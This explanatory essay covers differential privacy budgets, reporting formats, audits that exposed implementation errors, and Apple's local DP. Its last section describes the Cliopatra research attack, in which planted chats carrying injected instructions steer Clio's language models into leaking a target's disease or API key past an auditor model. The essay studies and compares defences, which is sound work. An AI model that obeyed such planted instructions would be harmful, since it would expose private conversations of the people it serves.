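With a privacy budget of 0.347, a release can raise an attacker's estimate of the probability that a participant has the disease from 50% to at most 67%. This guarantee is strong, but it covers only the published statistics. Anyone who learns from another source that a neighbour took part can already raise their estimate for that neighbour from 1 in 800 to 1 in 2.

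Setting the budget this way also doesn't account for accuracy. For one count, an epsilon of 0.347 means an average error of about 3 people, which hardly matters among 1,095. But the Crohn's study looked for genetic factors across the whole genome. If it published 1,000 counts and split the budget evenly among them, each would be off by about 2,900 on average, more than the number of participants. Methods that start from risk can produce a budget too small for a study to be worth publishing, and someone must then decide whether to publish fewer results or accept more risk.

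### The same noise, seen by an analyst

*Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (De Fondeville, 2026) also considers accuracy. De Fondeville, of Switzerland's Federal Statistical Office, points out that attackers and honest analysts face the same problem, since both have to draw conclusions from noisy figures. Statisticians already measure how well a test does this by its power, the probability that it detects a real effect, which for an attack is its TPR.

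De Fondeville measures the attacker's gain by the relative disclosure risk, the largest factor by which a release can multiply an attacker's prior belief. With the hospital's noise and the attack at an FPR of 1%, a prior belief of 1% can rise to 8.5%, a factor of 8.5. A belief of 50% can rise to 90%, which is far more dangerous for the patient even though the factor is only 1.8. If a limit is set on the factor alone, the attacker's final belief therefore also needs checking.

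In the hospital example, the noise that holds the attacker to a TPR of 9.2% barely affects the analyst. Suppose the hospital expects 120 cases, chance makes this number vary with a standard deviation of about 11, and the analyst wants to detect a rise of 30 at the 5% significance level. The power is about 86% without added noise, and it is still 86% with that noise, which is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. Raising the standard deviation to 10 lowers the power to 65%. The smaller amount of noise has so little effect because one patient is small compared with the ordinary variation in the count.

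De Fondeville describes two ways to use such calculations. In a privacy-first strategy, the data holder fixes the risk and accepts whatever statistical power remains. In a utility-first strategy, the data holder fixes the power the analysis needs and then decides whether the resulting risk is acceptable. The second seems more honest when an analysis has one clear purpose, since nobody benefits from a release that is too noisy to use. However, it requires the data holder to be willing to publish nothing if the risk is too high.

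### LinkedIn's post analytics

An attack can also show a company that it needs a provable limit. LinkedIn tells a post's author what kinds of people viewed it, such as their most common employers and job titles. Its researchers tested whether an author could identify viewers by combining these totals and watching them change in real time, although they had never seen anyone do this. AdExchanger (2024) reports that they found a small amount of demographic information could identify about 9% of viewers.

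In response, LinkedIn built PEDAL (Privacy-Enhanced Data Analytics Layer) and released it in late 2023. It applies several differentially private algorithms to the records of individual views before they reach the analytics platform. The attack is a good reason for adding noise, but nothing in the reporting indicates that its success rate determined how much. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, on the blog Ted is writing things, includes the post analytics among deployments without a precise epsilon or a stated unit of privacy. Outsiders therefore can't work out how well the system would resist a better attack.

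LinkedIn has been more open about a similar service that lets marketers query who engages with their content. Each query has an epsilon of 0.15, and a monthly cap on queries keeps the total to 34.9. Asking the same question twice on one day returns the same noisy answer, so a marketer can't average the noise away. The total covers one user, one month and one analyst, so it doesn't account for several analysts pooling their answers. Even for a single analyst, an epsilon of 34.9 guarantees very little.

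### How to report a guarantee

A single pair of epsilon and delta may be a poor way to describe a guarantee if it can turn a limit of 9% into one of 80%. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that researchers should stop using such a pair as the main format for reporting DP-SGD guarantees. In one of their examples, a large image classifier, the full calculation limits the TPR to 61% at an FPR of 10%, while the pair for the same model only limits it to 99.95%.

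They also object that epsilons at different deltas aren't comparable. The hospital's noise has an epsilon of 4.4 at a delta of 10⁻⁵ and 5.8 at 10⁻⁸, although the protection is the same. Researchers usually choose delta based on the size of the dataset, so published epsilons often have different deltas. A realistic procedure with an epsilon of 8 at a delta of 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with an epsilon of 6 at 10⁻⁵.

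Gomez and colleagues would report μ instead. Software can find the smallest μ whose curve doesn't overstate the privacy shown by the real one. They measure a format's error by how far both error rates must shift to make up for what the format leaves out. For the image classifier, this error is 21.7% with the epsilon and delta pair and 0.1% with μ. For Laplace noise, epsilon alone does slightly better than μ, at 3.43% against 3.70%.

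Cyffers defends the privacy budget, epsilon, as a standard way to communicate guarantees. People find it hard to interpret, but they also find it hard to judge how accurate a classifier must be for a given task, and nobody has abandoned accuracy. Whether a disclosure does harm also depends on who receives the information and on what terms, which no single number can express. Cyffers worries that complaints about epsilon push organisations towards protections with no guarantee.

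This is a good argument for having a common number that follows from a proof, but it gives little reason to prefer epsilon and delta to μ, which is also a differential privacy parameter. Cyffers doesn't compare the two when arguing for the budget. For DP-SGD, Gomez and colleagues seem to be right, since reporting epsilon and delta discards information that the accounting software has already calculated.

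Existing guidance uses epsilon, so applying it here requires a conversion to μ. Kulynych and Honkela suggest dividing a familiar epsilon by 5 to get a cautious μ, or by 3 if very rare events don't matter. The exact conversion depends on the attack's false positive rate. With delta at zero, an epsilon of 2 corresponds to a μ of 0.88 at a false positive rate of 1%, but 0.47 at a rate of 0.001%.

In *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε*, Terada, Ito and colleagues (2026) keep the epsilon scale but drop delta. They report the smallest epsilon that, with delta at zero, would give the same limit on the TPR at a stated FPR. For the hospital's noise, this epsilon is 2.9 at an FPR of 0.1%, 2.2 at 1% and 1.4 at 10%. For the 2020 US census, whose official epsilon of 19.61 alarmed many readers, it is 4.25 at 1% and 2.94 at 5%. They also show that both the single pair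 and μ can rank Laplace and Gaussian noise of equal variance in the wrong order.

Experts interviewed for *We Need a Standard* (2025) wanted a privacy label to include epsilon and delta, the unit of privacy, the results of attacks and an explanation of what the numbers mean. The unit probably matters most to patients with several hospital visits.

### The FPR, the prior and the tolerable risk

Setting a limit on attack success still requires someone to decide how much risk to accept. Kulynych and colleagues calculate limits at FPRs of 1%, 5% and 10%, following the significance levels that scientists use, and they leave open whether these levels fit data protection law. Nothing about privacy makes 5% a natural choice. At that FPR, an attacker who searches a city of a million people wrongly accuses about 50,000 of them, while an employer who checks 20 staff makes one mistake on average.

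The choice of FPR has a large effect on the noise. Suppose the hospital wants a positive result to multiply an attacker's odds by at most 10. At an FPR of 1%, this is the earlier limit of a 10% TPR, and it requires a standard deviation of 0.96. At an FPR of 0.001%, the same factor of 10 requires 1.83, slightly more than the 1.76 the hospital would have needed using epsilon and delta. Most of the accuracy gained by direct calibration therefore depends on deciding that attacks with very low FPRs don't need a tighter limit.

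Pathiraja and Reiter avoid relying on one prior by taking the smallest epsilon across all priors, but the profile is still a matter of opinion. They suggest that a data holder might object to an increase by "a factor of two or three" when the ratio starts at 1. A profile whose strictest limit is a factor of three gives a budget of 0.549, compared with 0.347 for a factor of two. De Fondeville calls choosing the acceptable level of risk a social and political decision, which depends on how sensitive the data are, who will receive the results and what good they might do. A statistician can tell a hospital that a certain amount of noise lets an attacker find at most 9% of patients at an FPR of 1%, but the hospital, its regulator and preferably the patients should decide whether 9% is acceptable for a register of HIV patients.

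## Budgets that were wrong as implemented or reported

The hospital's limit of 9% holds only if its software adds noise with a standard deviation of 1 and it publishes the count only once. Several teams have published budgets that their own code didn't meet, because it added too little noise or grouped the training data differently than the proof assumed. Others have reported a budget that was correct for a single item, although each user sent many. An attack can expose errors in the code by succeeding more often than the bound allows, which proves the bound false.

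### Testing a claimed epsilon

The membership formula uses epsilon to limit how well an attack can succeed. A privacy audit uses the same formula in reverse, working out from an attack's success how large epsilon must at least be.

1. Choose a test record, or canary, that should be easy to detect, such as a mislabelled image.
2. Train many models on a dataset without the canary, and as many again on the same dataset with the canary added.
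3. Run a membership attack on every model. The share of models it flags is its TPR among those trained with the canary and its FPR among the others.
4. Allow for luck by replacing the measured TPR with its lower confidence limit and the measured FPR with its upper one. Auditors usually take both from the Clopper–Pearson method, which calculates exact limits for a proportion.
5. Solve TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ for epsilon:

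ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If the result is higher than the claimed epsilon, the claim is false at the chosen level of confidence. Step 4 is essential because without it, an attack that flags one model correctly and none wrongly would appear to prove an infinite epsilon. The number of runs also limits how large the result can be. Even if an attack made no mistakes in 1,000 runs on each side, the 95% upper limit on its FPR would be about 0.3%, so the audit couldn't demonstrate an epsilon above about 5.8.

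In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited a new variant of DP-SGD called backpropagation clipping. Its developers had reported 98.9% accuracy on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits, with an epsilon of 0.21 and a delta of 10⁻⁵. That was about 30 times better than the best earlier result. Tramèr and colleagues used a mislabelled digit with a checkerboard pattern in one corner as a canary. They trained 100,000 models with it and 100,000 without, and flagged a model whenever its loss on the canary was below 2.64.

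The attack flagged 4,922 of the models trained with the canary and 174 of the others. With an epsilon of 0.21 and the same FPR, it should have flagged at most about 216 of the first group. The confidence limits, which Tramèr and colleagues set so strictly that chance had less than one in ten billion odds of breaking them, were 4.491% for the TPR and 0.274% for the FPR. This gives

ε ≥ ln((0.04491 − 0.00001) / 0.00274) ≈ 2.79

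or more than ten times the claimed value. They had picked the canary and the loss threshold using other models, which they then discarded, so the result doesn't benefit from choosing the luckiest combination. It also didn't need so many models. A thousand would have refuted 0.21 with 99% confidence, in about eight hours on one GPU.

### A batch size counted twice

The cause was a mistake about sensitivity. Training code normally averages the loss over a batch, which divides each example's gradient by the batch size, here 4,096. The developers' code clipped each example's contribution after this division, so one example could still change a layer's gradient by the full clipping limit of 0.01. But the code divided this limit by 4,096 when calculating the noise, which made the noise 4,096 times too small.

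A correct proof for that much noise would give an epsilon above 10,000, by a rough calculation from the reported settings. The audit's figure of 2.79 was high enough to refute the claim but far too low to show the size of the error.

The developers acknowledged the mistake and began increasing the noise, which lowers accuracy significantly. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two very similar errors in other software. They suggest checking, without running an attack, that the gradient of a batch of B examples is never longer than B × s, where s is the most that one example can change it. The faulty code failed this check. Tramèr and colleagues could find the error only because the developers had released their code, which is a good reason to distrust a budget published without code.

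### Shuffled batches

A much more common error in DP-SGD is to report the epsilon for a batch sampling method that wasn't used. Poisson sampling, which includes each example with a fixed probability, produces batches of varying size, which slow down modern hardware. Most programmers instead shuffle the dataset and cut it into equal batches, but still report the epsilon for Poisson sampling. Abadi and colleagues did this in their 2016 paper on DP-SGD, where they assumed random sampling "for ease of analysis". According to *Fundamental Limitations of Favorable Privacy-Utility Guarantees for DP-SGD* (2026), practical implementations still shuffle.

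*How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?* (Chua, Ghazi and colleagues, 2024) compares epsilon under Poisson sampling and shuffling. For one pass through the data in 10,000 steps, with a noise multiplier of 0.5 and a delta of 10⁻⁶, epsilon is below 1.96 with Poisson sampling and above 10.99 with shuffling. Using the data in a fixed order, without shuffling, also gives about 10.99. With a noise multiplier of 1.3, epsilon is 0.031 with Poisson sampling and 0.26 with shuffling.

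Shuffling protects so little here because an attacker can use the other records to find the batch that contains the target. Suppose every other record adds −1 to the sum of gradients and the target adds +1. A batch of B records then sums to −B without the target and −B + 2 with it. If a blank record replaces the target, that batch sums to −B + 1. In both cases one batch differs from the rest, and an attacker who detects it through the noise can ignore the others. Poisson sampling draws each record independently, so the other records don't help the attacker locate the target.

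Annamalai, Balle and colleagues (2024), in *To Shuffle or not to Shuffle*, audited 101 combinations of settings from two well-known papers on private image classifiers and language models. One of the papers stated that it used shuffling. The other didn't mention it, but its code used a standard data loader that shuffles. In two thirds of the cases, leakage substantially exceeded the reported epsilon. The table gives the largest gap for each of four datasets:

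| Dataset | Reported epsilon | Lower limit from the audit |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 6.24 | 6.39 |
| Places-365 (photographs of scenes) | 7.53 | 13.54 |
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 3.00 | 9.80 |
| MNLI (pairs of sentences) | 3.00 | 12.73 |

An epsilon of 12.73 lets a 10% suspicion rise above 99.99%, compared with about 70% at an epsilon of 3. But these audits assume an attacker who chooses the gradients of all the records, which would ruin a real model. Annamalai and colleagues therefore also audited small networks trained on real images of clothing, with batches of 100 and a reported epsilon of 1. With the strongest attacker, they found that the true epsilon was at least 4.06. With an attacker who could insert only the target's gradient and one other per batch, the lower bound was 3.55. A similar attack on batches of 1,000 gave a lower bound of only 0.96.

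Tests with the weakest attacker, who could insert only the target's gradient, never measured an epsilon above the reported one. An auditor who tried only this attacker would have approved every model, although the reported guarantee was false. Differential privacy covers every record and every attack, but an audit tests only a few of each, so an audit that finds no violation can't confirm a budget. Failed attacks on InstaHide couldn't confirm its security for the same reason.

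Some programs shuffle even less thoroughly, either mixing records only within a small buffer or forming the batches first and then shuffling whole batches. Annamalai and colleagues found about 290 public code files for non-private training that shuffled whole batches, compared with about 10,800 that shuffled before batching. If a developer added noise to such a program and reported an epsilon of 0.1, the true value could be at least 1.

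The error is avoidable. *Scalable DP-SGD* (Chua, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do Poisson sampling on very large datasets, and *VaultGemma* used a version of it. The method draws each batch at random, then pads or trims it to a fixed size. The padding took up less than 2% of a batch and hardly slowed training, so at least at that scale, efficiency is no longer a strong reason to shuffle instead.

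### How much audits find now

Audits with many training runs are the most precise, but they are practical only for small models. Annamalai and colleagues needed 5.7 to 38.8 hours on four high-end GPUs to collect a million observations for each of three small networks. With little noise, their estimates were still rising after a billion observations, even for a simplified version of DP-SGD. VaultGemma's training used 2,048 chips, so repeating it even a thousand times would be impractical.

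The approach that needs less computation trains only one model. The auditor prepares many canaries, flips a coin for each to decide whether to include it, and after training guesses which were included. If delta is zero, an attacker can do no better than someone who guesses each canary correctly with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε). If an auditor gets 600 of 1,000 right, the 95% lower limit on that probability is about 57%, so epsilon is at least 0.3. Getting all 1,000 right would show an epsilon of at least 5.8. Annamalai and colleagues didn't use such audits because they considered them too loose for DP-SGD, even with powerful attackers.

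Newer methods reduce this looseness by testing the whole trade-off curve instead of a single epsilon. Meta's free auditing software, described in *PrivacyGuard* (Melis, Grange and colleagues, 2025), includes one such method. The paper also reports a test of LiRA on image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, with one target model and seven shadow models. The software's "empirical epsilon" was 2.37 when some shadow models had been trained on the target record, and 1.11 when the attack used only shadow models that hadn't.

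These were ordinary classifiers trained without added noise, so they have no proven finite epsilon. Someone who compared the 1.11 with VaultGemma's proven 2 might conclude that the unprotected classifier was the more private model. The software's summary figure is also the upper end of a confidence interval, taken at the attack threshold where that upper end is highest. This is a sensible warning for a developer, but refuting a claimed budget requires the lower end.

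Small changes in training can also alter what an audit detects. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) tested a defence on CIFAR-10 models. The audited lower limit ranged from 0 to 1.37 depending on the defence's scoring rule, while accuracy stayed close to 71%. A limit of 0 means the audit detected no leakage, which doesn't rule leakage out.

### Apple's daily allowance

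Auditing the noise wouldn't have revealed the problem with Apple's first use of differential privacy, in 2016. Apple collected data such as new words and emoji from people who had agreed to share it. Each device added noise before sending anything, an arrangement called local differential privacy, which is meant to protect users even from the company. Apple didn't publish its epsilon, so Tang, Korolova and colleagues reverse-engineered the software to find it in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12* (2017).

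For emoji and new words, they confirmed that the software used the epsilon in its configuration files. Every single item had an epsilon of 1 or 2, which is fairly strict. The trouble was the number of items:

| Type of data | Epsilon per item | Items allowed per day | Epsilon per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
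| Total | | | 16 |

Macs didn't yet send links into apps, so their actual maximum was 6 a day. The iPhone version allowed 14. The allowance renewed daily, and any unused part carried over. Under simple composition, 16 a day adds up to 480 after a month and has no upper limit over the life of a device. Apple hadn't advertised any budget, although Cyffers cites this case as a small advertised budget that degraded. That secrecy let Apple change the settings unnoticed. Tang and colleagues found that the daily allowance had risen by at least 29 in a test version of the next iPhone system.

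AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says* reports that Apple disagreed with many of the study's points, and that Google claimed a lifetime epsilon limit of 8 or 9 for a similar system in its Chrome browser. Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, published later, gives an epsilon of 2 or 4 per contribution and allows one or two contributions per feature per day. Together, the listed limits allow a total epsilon of at least 30 a day. Apple says it stores no names, device identifiers or internet addresses with the data, so it can't tell which contributions came from the same person.

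If someone answers the same yes-or-no question every day with an epsilon of 1, each answer is true with a probability of 73%, but the majority answer over 30 days is right more than 99% of the time. To find that majority, an attacker must link the 30 answers to one person. Removing identifiers makes this harder, but users must then trust Apple to remove them, which local differential privacy was supposed to make unnecessary. Brogan reports in *Privacy gaps in Apple's data collection scheme revealed* that researchers at Imperial College London later showed that an attacker could infer a user's preferred emoji skin tone and political leanings from data of this kind.

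### The same noise under another unit

Apple's epsilon could be described as 1 per emoji, 16 per day or 480 per month for the same software. The smallest figure corresponds to what NIST, the US standards agency, calls *event-level privacy*, a guarantee that covers one event, such as a single transaction. This unit is reasonable if each event is sensitive on its own and unrelated to the others. But people tend to reuse their favourite emoji, so a person's contributions together reveal much more than any one of them does.

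Changing the assumed attacker can have a similar effect. Cyffers gives the example of n people who each send noisy gradients to a server, which adds them up. The total contains n independent noise terms, whose combined standard deviation is √n times that of one term. If each message has an epsilon of 10 against the server and there are 10,000 people, the epsilon against someone who sees only the totals is about 0.1. Both figures are correct, but the guarantee of 0.1 does not cover attacks by the server.

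A larger epsilon for a whole person can be a stronger guarantee than a small one for a single record. *Multi-Epoch Matrix Factorization Mechanisms for Private Machine Learning* (2022) notes that one user may contribute thousands of training examples to a language model. It cites a model that Google had launched with a guarantee covering everything a user contributed, at a ρ of 0.81, which converts to an epsilon of about 6.9 at a delta of 10⁻⁵. For someone who contributed 1,000 examples, that is much stronger than an epsilon of 1 per example.

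## Analysing chatbot conversations: Clio, Urania and a later attack

People tell chatbots about their symptoms, debts and marital problems. Chatbot companies want to know what people use their products for, both to improve them and to catch misuse, and some publish what they find. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, analyses conversations with a heuristic system called Clio. Google researchers built a differentially private alternative called Urania. In 2026, researchers ran the same attack on versions of both, which allows a rare direct comparison between layers of heuristics and noise with a large epsilon.

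### Clio's stages and safeguards

Clio shows analysts patterns in millions of conversations without requiring anyone to read them. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe these stages:

1. A small language model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for.
2. Another model turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a standard clustering algorithm, k-means, groups similar conversations.
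3. A larger language model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description.
4. Clio sorts the clusters into broader groups, which analysts can browse as a map or a tree.

Clio gives detailed results, and a run on 100,000 conversations costs about $49. In a test on 19,476 synthetic conversations, it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. On real traffic, it helped Anthropic find and ban a network of automated accounts producing spam.

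Clio has four layers of privacy protection. It instructs the first model to leave out private details, then drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts. It instructs the larger model to leave out private details too. Finally, an auditor model reads the descriptions and removes clusters that could identify someone. Tamkin and colleagues considered differential privacy hard to apply to such rich text, so they relied on tests.

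For the main test, the auditor model rated 5,000 conversations from 1 (identifies an individual) to 5 (identifies nobody), with 3 or higher counting as acceptable. About 10% of the raw conversations scored 1 or 2, compared with 1.5% of the summaries after the first step. Nearly all the final cluster descriptions scored 5, and the rest scored 4. Anthropic tells users that its testing has validated that Clio's outputs contain no identifiable private information.

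This is good evidence about accidental leaks, but nobody in the test was trying to make Clio leak. The model that measured the leaks was also the same kind as the one used for the fourth layer of protection. Tamkin and colleagues checked this auditor model separately on 1,237 examples, and it was right 98% of the time. But they made the bad examples by inserting fictional private details, such as names, addresses and financial information, into harmless descriptions. The check therefore showed that the model could detect conspicuous details, which an attacker doesn't need to include.

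### How Urania adds noise

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, replaced Clio's safeguards with noise at each point where private data could affect the output:

1. Turn each conversation into a list of numbers, much as Clio does.
2. Find the cluster centres with a differentially private version of k-means, and assign each conversation to the nearest centre.
3. Count the conversations in each cluster, add noise, and skip clusters whose noisy count is too low.
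4. Have a language model choose up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations, from a fixed list of about 200. Count the keywords in each cluster, add noise to the counts, and keep the most frequent ones.
5. Have a language model write a summary from those keywords alone.

Steps 2, 3 and 4 each have their own epsilon, and the total is their sum. Each conversation falls into only one cluster, so the budget for keywords doesn't grow with the number of clusters. The last step is post-processing. The model is not given any conversations, so its output can't reveal more about them than the noisy keywords do. If the keyword list itself comes from private conversations, building it also uses some of the budget.

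The noise in step 4 has to hide up to five keywords from one conversation, so its scale is 5 divided by the keyword epsilon. With a keyword epsilon of 1, each count is typically off by about 5. This error is small relative to the counts of common keywords, but it obscures rare ones.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Clio's code isn't public, so they compared Urania with a simplified copy that adds no noise, and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. They also asked a language model which system's summary better described a conversation. The totals in the table include the budgets they varied, plus 1 for cluster sizes and 1 for the keyword list.

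| Total epsilon | Topics covered | Model prefers Urania's summary |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.8% | 64% |
| 8 | 27.1% | 69% |
| 14 | 46.1% | 65% |
| 17 | 72.3% | 62% |
| no noise | 90.7% | not given |

The figures in the right-hand column hardly change while coverage falls by nine tenths, so they are weak evidence that privacy doesn't reduce quality. They also compare two poor sets of summaries, since both averaged below 1.4 out of 5 when the model scored them separately. Liu and colleagues' examples show the loss more clearly. In one, a user asked whether the chatbot spoke Russian. The simplified Clio filed this under Russian language support, and Urania filed it under "AI-Powered Applications and Open Source Technology", perhaps because the list of keywords doesn't include a word like "Russian".

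Most of the lost coverage comes from the clustering. Urania produces about 3,700 clusters at a total privacy budget of 17, but only about 300 at 5. When the budget drops from 17 to 14, the number of summaries falls by 11% but coverage falls by 36%. The noise therefore seems to remove some kinds of topic much faster than others, though Liu and colleagues couldn't tell which kinds. Losing small and unusual topics first would be a serious drawback for a company looking for new kinds of misuse.

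### What one conversation covers

Urania's guarantee applies to a single conversation. By simple composition, the epsilon for someone with 20 conversations in the dataset is 100 at the strictest setting in the table. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a guarantee for whole users to future work. In Google's announcement, *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, Knop and Liu (2025) describe epsilon as a limit on the influence of "any single user's contributions", but this is true only if each user has one conversation.

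They also write that the guarantee makes it impossible for the language model to reveal sensitive data, for example through prompt injection (planting instructions in text that a model will read). This claim is also too strong, because the guarantee permits almost anything if epsilon is large enough.

Liu and colleagues tested the privacy of both systems using 100 synthetic conversations, including a sensitive medical one. They ran each system with and without that conversation, and attacked it by looking for a summary that closely resembled the conversation. The attack's area under the ROC curve was 0.53 against Urania, at an epsilon of 21, and 0.58 against the simplified Clio, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

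Knop and Liu present the gap of 0.05 between the two systems as evidence of significantly stronger protection, but it could easily be chance. The test used 200 runs, half of them with the sensitive conversation, and with that many runs the score from random guessing has a standard deviation of about 0.04. The result also didn't show that Clio was nearly safe, because a passive search for similar text was a weak attack.

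### The Cliopatra attack

*Cliopatra* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, March 2026, revised October 2026) tests an active attack. The attacker is an outsider who wants to learn which disease a particular person discussed with a chatbot, and who knows the person's age and gender, at least one symptom, and a list of diseases the person might have. The attacker can also open accounts, query the language models that Clio uses and read the cluster descriptions it produces.

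Clio's minimum cluster size, meant as a protection, helps this attacker. In the experiments, Clio dropped clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. The attacker plants 49 chats that resemble what the target probably wrote, so the cluster's description appears in the output only if the target's chat joins them. The planted chats also contain instructions that steer Clio's models into mentioning the medical history in the cluster, all of which is the target's.

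Hiding a person in a group of 50 protects them only if the other 49 are real people. According to *Research highlight*, a post on the blog *Ted is writing things*, researchers have known for decades that k-anonymity fails against attackers who can insert records. The new part of this attack is the use of prompt injection to extract the content of the target's record.

Annamalai and colleagues tested their attack on their own copy of Clio, not on Anthropic's system. For each of 100 targets, they added one synthetic medical chat to 1,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public dataset. A language model given the target's age, gender and one symptom, but not Clio's output, picked the right disease from 47 possibilities 22% of the time.

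Using the output of a copy of Clio built on Qwen 3 models, the attacker extracted the disease from up to 65% of the chats, and nearly every answer was right. With Claude models, the attacker extracted the disease for 17% of the targets and gave no answer for the other 83%.

Although 17% is lower than the 22% that guessing achieves, the attacker knows that those 17 answers are correct, whereas someone who guesses can't tell the 22 correct answers from the 78 wrong ones. The March version of the paper reported 39% for Claude models because the attacker in that version guessed whenever Clio revealed nothing. A better guesser would also raise that kind of score, but wouldn't change the number of answers the attacker is sure of. The language model's guesses were right 36% of the time when it was first given an example of each disease.

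The first step explains much of the variation between models. It is supposed to remove private details, and later steps can leak only those it misses. The disease remained in 73% of the small Qwen model's summaries, 51% of Llama's, 49% of Claude's and 39% of Gemma's.

The method also works outside medicine. Another test with Claude models targeted 100 chats, each containing a random 24-character API key, which works like a password for software. The attacker recovered 56% of the keys, although guessing even one was practically impossible. However, the invented users had asked for the key to appear unchanged, which may have made the first step more likely to keep it.

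### An auditor that flagged nothing

When the attacker knew five symptoms, 163 cluster descriptions across the four model families revealed the target's disease. The auditor model, which should have caught these leaks, flagged none of them and gave 57.7% a perfect score of 5. Replacing it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more capable than some of the models it replaced, made no difference.

The auditor model's explanations show why a 98% score on the earlier check didn't help. The descriptions contained no names or places, and the model treated ages, genders and diseases as general information. That is right for most readers, because a man's age and illness don't identify him unless the reader already knows his age and symptoms and planted the other 49 chats. The auditor model is given only the text, so it can't account for what a reader already knows, and privacy depends on that.

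A human reviewer might be suspicious of a cluster with such specific details, so Annamalai and colleagues built a version of the attack that mostly leaves out age and gender and marks the cluster with a number that only the attacker recognises. This version's confident answers were still all correct.

### Leakage at epsilons of 25 and 50

Annamalai and colleagues then attacked a version of Urania at two budgets. The table gives the attack's precision, the share of its confident answers that were right. The last column gives the number of targets, out of 100, whose disease Clio revealed to an attacker who knew five symptoms.

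| Models | Urania, epsilon 25 | Urania, epsilon 50 | Clio | Diseases revealed by Clio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 51% | 100% | 100% | 77 |
| Gemma | 15% | 71% | 100% | 37 |
| Llama | 35% | 58% | 100% | 23 |
| Claude | 48% | 65% | 100% | 26 |

The measured leakage is encouraging at an epsilon of 25 and alarming at 50. A language model that knows five symptoms can guess the disease correctly about half the time without seeing any system's output. At 25, the attack's answers are no more reliable than such a guess. At 50, they are somewhat more reliable with three of the model families and always correct with Qwen.

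The noisy keyword counts can explain such a steep rise. Suppose that half the budget goes to the counts, that each chat may contribute five keywords, and that the planted chats mention no disease. The target's disease then has a true count of 1, and the other 46 have counts of 0. At a total epsilon of 25, each count gets noise at an epsilon of 12.5/5, or 2.5. The noise Urania uses raises a 0 to at least 1 with probability

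e^(−2.5) / (1 + e^(−2.5)) ≈ 7.6%

On average, 3.5 wrong diseases then seem to have been mentioned, and the attacker can't tell which disease is real. At a total of 50, the probability is 0.67% and the average is 0.3, so the right disease is usually the only one that appears. The same calculation suggests that Urania would leak less at the budgets Liu and colleagues tested. At their loosest setting, with a keyword epsilon of 5, about 12 wrong diseases would appear.

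None of this protection follows from the guarantee. As in the Crohn's study, the odds between two diseases can change by a factor of up to e^(2ε), and at an epsilon of 25 even e^ε is about 72 billion. For the guarantee to keep an attacker's 22% guess from rising above 50%, Urania would need an epsilon of about 0.63. Its coverage had already fallen to 7.8% at an epsilon of 5.

The case for a large budget is that noise added at a budget of 25 stopped an attack that got past all four of Clio's layers. The noise worked without anyone having to foresee prompt injection, because it obscures the counts whatever the planted chats contain. The medical imaging and image classifier experiments also supported using a large budget.

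The argument against relying on this result is that it comes from only two budgets, and nobody measured where between an epsilon of 25 and 50 the protection fails. An attack designed for Clio is also unlikely to be the best one against Urania. Each epsilon covers a single conversation, so a patient who discusses the same illness in two conversations, each with an epsilon of 25, has a combined epsilon of 50. Annamalai and colleagues assume one conversation per user and warn that this may not hold in practice. The table shows how far to trust the attack's answers at each budget, but not how many people the attack exposed.

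They also tested a stripped-down Urania that skips the noisy check on cluster size and uses the possible diseases as its keyword list. A real list of 200 general keywords might not include the target's disease, and then this attack would find nothing. The table's results for Urania are therefore closer to a worst case than to what we should expect in practice.

### How much of this applies to the real Clio

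Every target chat was synthetic, for good ethical reasons, and a generated chat that packs age, gender, symptoms and diagnosis into one message is an easier target than a rambling real one. The samples were also smaller than the hundreds of thousands of conversations Clio normally runs on, and larger runs are harder to attack. With clusters averaging 50 chats, a run on 1,000 chats has about 20 clusters and a run on 100,000 has about 2,000, so the target's chat is more likely to end up in a different cluster in the larger run. With Claude models, the attacker extracted the disease for only 2% of targets at 100,000 chats.

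The 2% rate comes from only two targets out of 100, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%. Annamalai and colleagues argue that exposing even a few targets with certainty is a serious breach. That is a fair standard for a system whose makers described its leaks as undetectable, though 2% is far lower than 65%.

Restricted access was another defence. When only Anthropic's staff could see most of Clio's output, an outsider would have needed help from a curious employee. The post on the blog *Ted is writing things* conceded in a footnote that Clio might not need differential privacy as long as its results stayed inside the company. In August 2026, however, Anthropic announced that three outside research groups had each used the system, by then renamed Anthropic Insights, to study about 250,000 conversations. It also published the cluster data from their studies.

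Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) is the company's fullest public response to this kind of attack, though it doesn't mention *Cliopatra* by name in discussing it. The appendix considers an outsider who plants conversations to expose a target, and calls this "possible" but far too difficult for the reward. Anthropic publishes the sampling period only after a study ends, so the attacker wouldn't know when to plant chats or which questions the researchers were asking. The planted chats would then have to be selected in random sampling, form a tight cluster, and get past automated and human review.

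Random sampling is the strongest of these points. If a study samples one conversation in a thousand, the attacker needs to plant about 49,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's chat still has only a 0.1% chance of being there. Annamalai and colleagues reply that an attacker can make no claim when the attempt fails and trust the result when it works. This is little use against one chosen person, but could suit an attacker who tries thousands of targets and doesn't care which is exposed. Annamalai and colleagues haven't tested an attack on many people at once.

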